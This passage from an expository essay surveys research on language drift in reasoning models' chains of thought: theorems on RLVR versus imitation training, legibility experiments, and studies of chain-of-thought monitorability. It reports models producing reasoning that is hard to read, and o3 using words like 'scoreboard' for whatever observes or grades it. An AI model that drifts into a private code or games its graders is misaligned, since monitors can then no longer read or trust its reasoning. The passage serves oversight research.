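The sender can simplify its rule. If it said "warm" for every reading above 0.4, instead of only for those between 0.4 and 0.8, the rule would fall within the listener's class, and only drift would cause errors. However, the listener could no longer tell from the word which days are hot.

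A sender can also help by choosing good examples. To teach a fixed threshold to within 1%, the sender can replace the 300 or so random days with two readings less than 0.01 apart, one on each side of the threshold. For the rule with 100 boundaries, 200 well-chosen readings can replace the window of 10,000, and a listener who can store only 500 readings can hold them all.

If the listener lacks a concept, the sender can teach it. Taşkesen's limit of L + 1 rounds applies if the concept is within the listener's horizon and the sender knows what the listener already understands. A sender who addresses millions of people at once may not know what each of them understands, and then faces the problem of the shared course.

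The sender may also have to slow down. Suppose the listener is ten concepts behind, each concept builds on the last, and the listener can learn one per round. The listener catches up after 20 rounds if the sender adds a new concept every two rounds, but never catches up if the sender adds one every round. The sender could wait, or keep using the old concepts with this listener and the new ones elsewhere.

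None of this helps with a concept outside the listener's horizon. The sender then has to decide what to leave out, much as Conitzer's council does for the ants, and the listener can't judge whether the omission matters. Even within the horizon, the listener has to trust the sender's choice of lessons until they can test what they have learned, as a chess player can by seeing whether they win more games.

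## Measured drift in the language of AI models

Reasoning models are language models that write a chain of thought before their final answer. Developers and other AI models acting as monitors read these chains to find out how a model reached its answer and what it might do next. In the terms used so far, the hidden situation is the step the model is working through, the output is the text it writes for that step, and training can change the mapping between them.

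### Why the wording is free to move

A language model first learns to predict human text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve its reasoning. The model writes several chains of thought for each question, each followed by an answer. A program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the chains that led to correct answers more likely.

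The program doesn't check the wording. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives an example from a small model. Asked how much a dog's grooming costs after a 30% discount on $100, the model called the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracted the discount and correctly answered $70. It received the same reward as if it had written about the cost of the grooming. If the model also reads the phrase in this new sense when it continues its own text, the change doesn't affect its answers. As with the relabelled temperatures in an earlier section, two codes that lead to the same result earn the same reward.

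Imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of every word in a set of example chains. A model that swapped "grooming" for "dog" would fit the examples less well at that word, so training would push it back.

Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 in which "Ear illusions." appears as a complete sentence among remarks about code.

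### Measuring drift as a divergence

Sullivan and Koller define language drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If people write a text with probability P and the model writes it with probability Q, the divergence is

Σ P · ln(P/Q),

summed over all possible texts. A text here is a chain of thought together with its answer, and the drift is the average divergence over prompts. Nobody can calculate P for all human writing, so the theorems treat it as fixed but unknown.

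Suppose people start a conclusion with "so" half the time and with "therefore" the other half.

| Model writes "so" | Model writes "therefore" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.51 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.61 |
| 100% | 0% | infinite |

The divergence is large when the model stops writing things that people write, but it is much less sensitive to things the model adds. A model that wrote gibberish half the time and otherwise wrote exactly as people do would have a divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69. By this measure it would have drifted less than a model that writes "so" 99% of the time, although it would be far harder to read.

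### What each kind of training permits

Sullivan and Koller treat an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They prove that the drift in such a run has no upper limit:

1. For each question, take the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write, and follow it with the answer most likely to be correct.
2. Mix the original model with a model that always does this. Increasing the second model's share never lowers the reward.
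3. As that share approaches 100%, the probability of every other chain approaches zero. People do write those other chains, so the divergence grows without limit.

An imitation run is any sequence of models whose fit to the example texts never gets worse. Sullivan and Koller assume the examples come from a distribution that gives every possible text some probability. A model that made any human text extremely improbable would then fit the examples badly, so the drift has a finite upper limit.

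That limit can be enormous because it grows with the largest ratio between the probability that people write some text and the probability that it appears in the examples. If each word in a 100-word passage were twice as likely in people's writing as in the examples, the ratio would be 2^100, or about 10^30. The theorem therefore doesn't show that imitation keeps a model's language close to ordinary English.

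Neither theorem predicts what a real training run will do. The sequence in the proof moves towards a model chosen for its strangeness, and there is no particular reason to expect training to find that model. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR makes drift possible but doesn't cause it by itself, and that a given imitation run could drift more than a given RLVR run. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it starts from.

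### Whether a limit on drift costs reward

In a third theorem, Sullivan and Koller prove that for any cap developers put on the drift, some higher cap allows a higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the most likely answer. People sometimes give answers that this model never gives, so its divergence is infinite and no finite cap allows it. Mixing a little of it into the best model under a given cap raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed that cap.

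But the divergence in this proof can come entirely from certainty about the answer. Suppose people solve one kind of problem 90% of the time, and a model writes both correct and wrong solutions exactly as people do but produces fewer wrong ones.

| Model's share of wrong solutions | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 10%, as for people | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 |
| None | infinite |

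Every solution in this example is in plain English. With a cap of 1.06, the model would lose at most one answer in a million. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they haven't shown how steeply reward falls as the cap tightens, and that very little drift may be enough for some tasks.

One defence of the theorem uses problems that people usually get wrong. If a model keeps writing the usual human chains of reasoning but follows them with correct answers, the chains no longer mean what they did. However, the model could instead write the correct chains that people rarely produce. If people solve one problem in 1,000 and the model solves 99% of them using the same chains as those rare human solutions, the divergence is about 4.6, yet anyone who could follow the human solutions could follow the model's.

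Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether rewarding a model for consistent language lowers its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its chains of thought. Sullivan and Koller cite its developers' finding that rewarding consistent language made the text more readable but lowered performance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which rewarding only accuracy reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy. Language mixing is an uncertain example of drift, since bilingual people do it too. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested their third theorem experimentally.

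### Three small models and grade-school mathematics

Their experiment tests whether RLVR leads to more drift than imitation in practice. They trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. These were base models, which have learned only to predict text, so easy problems could stand in for the hard ones that larger models face. They trained each model five times with each method, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

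Since nobody can calculate the divergence directly, Sullivan and Koller measured legibility instead. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. They gave each partial chain, without the question, to three other small models, which predicted the answer it was leading to. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

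The legibility figures below compare the two kinds of training across all ten cuts. Each figure is an area between two curves, not a percentage. A negative figure means that readers followed the RLVR chains less well than the imitation chains.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting a correct first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
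| Accuracy after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at roughly equal accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same, at roughly equal accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference between the models to how new the task was to each. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it often went on to invent another question after answering. About two thirds of its improvement under RLVR came from learning to stop after the answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn behaviour that they hardly showed before training, and Sullivan and Koller suggest that new ways of writing arise as a side effect of the search for that behaviour. If they are right, drift will be greatest on the problems that extend what models can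 do.

The results fit this account but are weak evidence for it. Only one of the three models, Qwen, was familiar with the task, and it differs from the other two in other ways as well. The imitation runs copied GSM8K's own solutions, whose style may have been in the readers' training data. The measure also mixes clarity with timing, because a perfectly clear chain scores badly if its decisive step comes last.

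The drift was also mild. One Llama chain contains "2 - 25 = 23", which is the right subtraction written backwards. In a Gemma chain about two friends, Lily's 50 friends become "50 + 50 = 100", and the model then adds 20 to reach the correct total of 120. A reader who has the question can see what went wrong in the Llama chain, but the correct answer in the Gemma chain hides that the stated steps don't support it.

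Sullivan and Koller tested whether the chains affected the answers by replacing a chain with one of similar length from another question. In the Llama RLVR runs, this lowered the average probability of the original answer by 0.59 to 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chains therefore had some effect on the answers, even where their wording was odd.

### Separate runs, separate codes

In a second test, each run's readers were the other four runs of the same model and method. The RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma understood one another less well than the imitation runs did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. The imitation runs had an advantage because they all copied the same texts, so the comparison doesn't show how far apart the RLVR runs were. But the result agrees with the earlier experiment on picture games, where each pair of agents seemed to develop its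 own code.

A glossary compiled from one training run may therefore not work for the next, even if the starting model and the questions are the same. A second model trained on the same task would not necessarily interpret the first model's language well either.

### Legibility in larger models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their chains of thought, then returned to coherent text for the final answer. Claude models were more legible. Models produced more illegible text on harder questions, and larger models produced more of it than smaller ones trained in the same way.

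Jose also cut chains off once their legibility dropped to a threshold and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible text helped the models. However, cutting a chain also shortens the reasoning, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with the strange wording.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful reasoning chains are to weaker models. They collected 84,396 chains from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions, and gave two much smaller models progressively longer openings to finish. A chain scored well if the small models reached the correct answer from many different cut-off points. More accurate models tended to produce less useful chains, with a rank correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after adjusting for length.

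The pattern has large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking, among the next most accurate at 70%, ranked first. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third, although Jose found its chains often illegible. These results are compatible because the two studies measure different things. A chain can contain passages of nonsense and still spell out every step. GPT-OSS-120B's problem may be closer to the missing prerequisites described in the previous section than to a changed language, since even a chain in clean English can skip steps that a weaker reader needs.

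Both studies compare finished models, which differ in size, training data and much else. Researchers have to follow a model during training to find out how its language changes.

### Following a model during training

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tracked monitorability during two of the company's large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability is how well another AI model can predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model used a hint, by reading its chain of thought. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI notes that it studied only two runs and that much longer training could still reduce monitorability.

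Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar pattern in two smaller models over 800 training steps, but the size of the gains depended on the training data. Their score, from 0 to 1, is the monitor's success rate when the property is present multiplied by its success rate when the property is absent. The table shows the average for the two models.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
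|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These results count against the idea that rewarding only the answer quickly makes reasoning unreadable. But Xiong and colleagues started from models that had already learned to write long chains of thought, so their runs may have involved less of the novelty that Sullivan and Koller blame for drift. A monitor can also detect that a model used a hint even if it misreads much of the rest of the reasoning.

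Rewards for brevity have a clearer effect. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to give correct answers with shorter chains of thought. An AI judge rated how fully and clearly each chain explained its answer, on a combined scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. On a broader set of questions, it fell only from 3.96 to 3.87 over the whole run. Part of the decline comes from steps the model left out rather than from changes in its language.

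The closest thing to a measurement of changing meanings is *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by the OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026). They examined successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be observing or grading the model from outside the scenario it was given. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. A familiar word used in a new sense is harder to spot than nonsense because the sentence can still look normal.

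Apollo Research, a testing organisation, measured the share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script across successive OpenAI models. It found 0.016% for GPT-5, 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2 and 0.55% for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is more than thirty times the share for either earlier model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The figures measure which script the models used, not whether words changed meaning, and a foreign word used in its ordinary sense is easy to translate.

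### Private shorthand

Some researchers who have read many chains of thought think talk of a new language is exaggerated. In their view, most of the odd text resembles the notes people write for themselves, with dropped verbs, clipped words and private abbreviations. Sullivan and Koller's own example of Claude's style, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", fits this description. It means that only owners can merge.

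Models' abbreviations often don't save space, as they should if the models were inventing a more efficient code. In one chain, DeepSeek V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. Another chain contained a Chinese phrase with one character replaced by another that sounds the same. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. Models don't type, so the model probably learned the error from human text.

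Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also find that current models lean strongly towards readable reasoning. In their account, readability suffers when a reward on the text conflicts with the reasoning needed to reach the answer. For example, a model tracking coin flips under a strict length penalty used abbreviations that made it unclear what it was tracking. A requirement to write in capital letters would cause no such conflict, because the model could still write out every step.

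If this is right, developers can undo much of the damage by changing the rewards. Anwar and colleagues trained their shortened model further, rewarding chains from which its answer was easier to predict. They also penalised the model for changing which answers followed from a given chain, so it couldn't easily raise its score by inventing a private code. On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the lost readability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost readability.

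Claude models are not a clean test of what happens when only the answer counts in training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally let its training signal depend on the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second such incident. Claude's readable chains of thought therefore don't establish that well-run training prevents drift.

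Even if the new wording is shorthand, part of the problem remains, because other people often can't read someone's private notes even when every word is English. Drift also doesn't require the new wording to be more efficient, since a reward based only on the answer does nothing to correct a word whose meaning changes. The new uses of "scoreboard", for example, saved no space.

### Whether the conditions for tracking hold

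None of these studies measures a drift rate as the earlier theorems define it, so nobody can check whether a model's language changes slowly enough for the ε²/d limit. Researchers could come closer to measuring one by adapting Sullivan and Koller's test between separate runs. They would cut off chains from one checkpoint, a saved version of the model, and let the next checkpoint finish them. A fall in agreement would show that the language had changed, but the test could miss a change that both checkpoints share.

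Developers can observe more than the outputs-only listener. They see the question, the chain and the answer, and can inspect the network's activations, but they have no labels for what each passage means. They can create some labels by experiment. If researchers insert a hint into a question and the answer changes, they know that the hint influenced the reasoning and can check whether a reader finds it in the chain. Both OpenAI and Xiong and colleagues use tests of this kind. These labels cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant, so a reader could pass every test without knowing what "scoreboard" had come to mean.

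Asking the model follow-up questions can also help. OpenAI did this with the original chain of thought still in context, and monitors made better predictions when they could read the model's reasoning about the questions. The final replies alone helped less. But the new reasoning is in the same drifting language, so it can't independently establish what that language means. A monitor that learned from its own interpretations of the reasoning could accumulate errors, much as a self-training listener does.

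Within a training run, the change may be gradual only on average. If 1% of the uses of "scoreboard" take on the new meaning at each checkpoint, successive checkpoints differ little overall, but each of those uses has jumped to a completely different meaning. Gradual self-training failed on the mixed batches of rotated digits for the same reason. Between releases, even the average can jump, as the figures for non-Latin script show. A new release from a separate training run may also have drifted in a different direction.

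Outsiders have much less data. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading proprietary models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A plain-English summary would read the same whether or not the language of the reasoning had changed.
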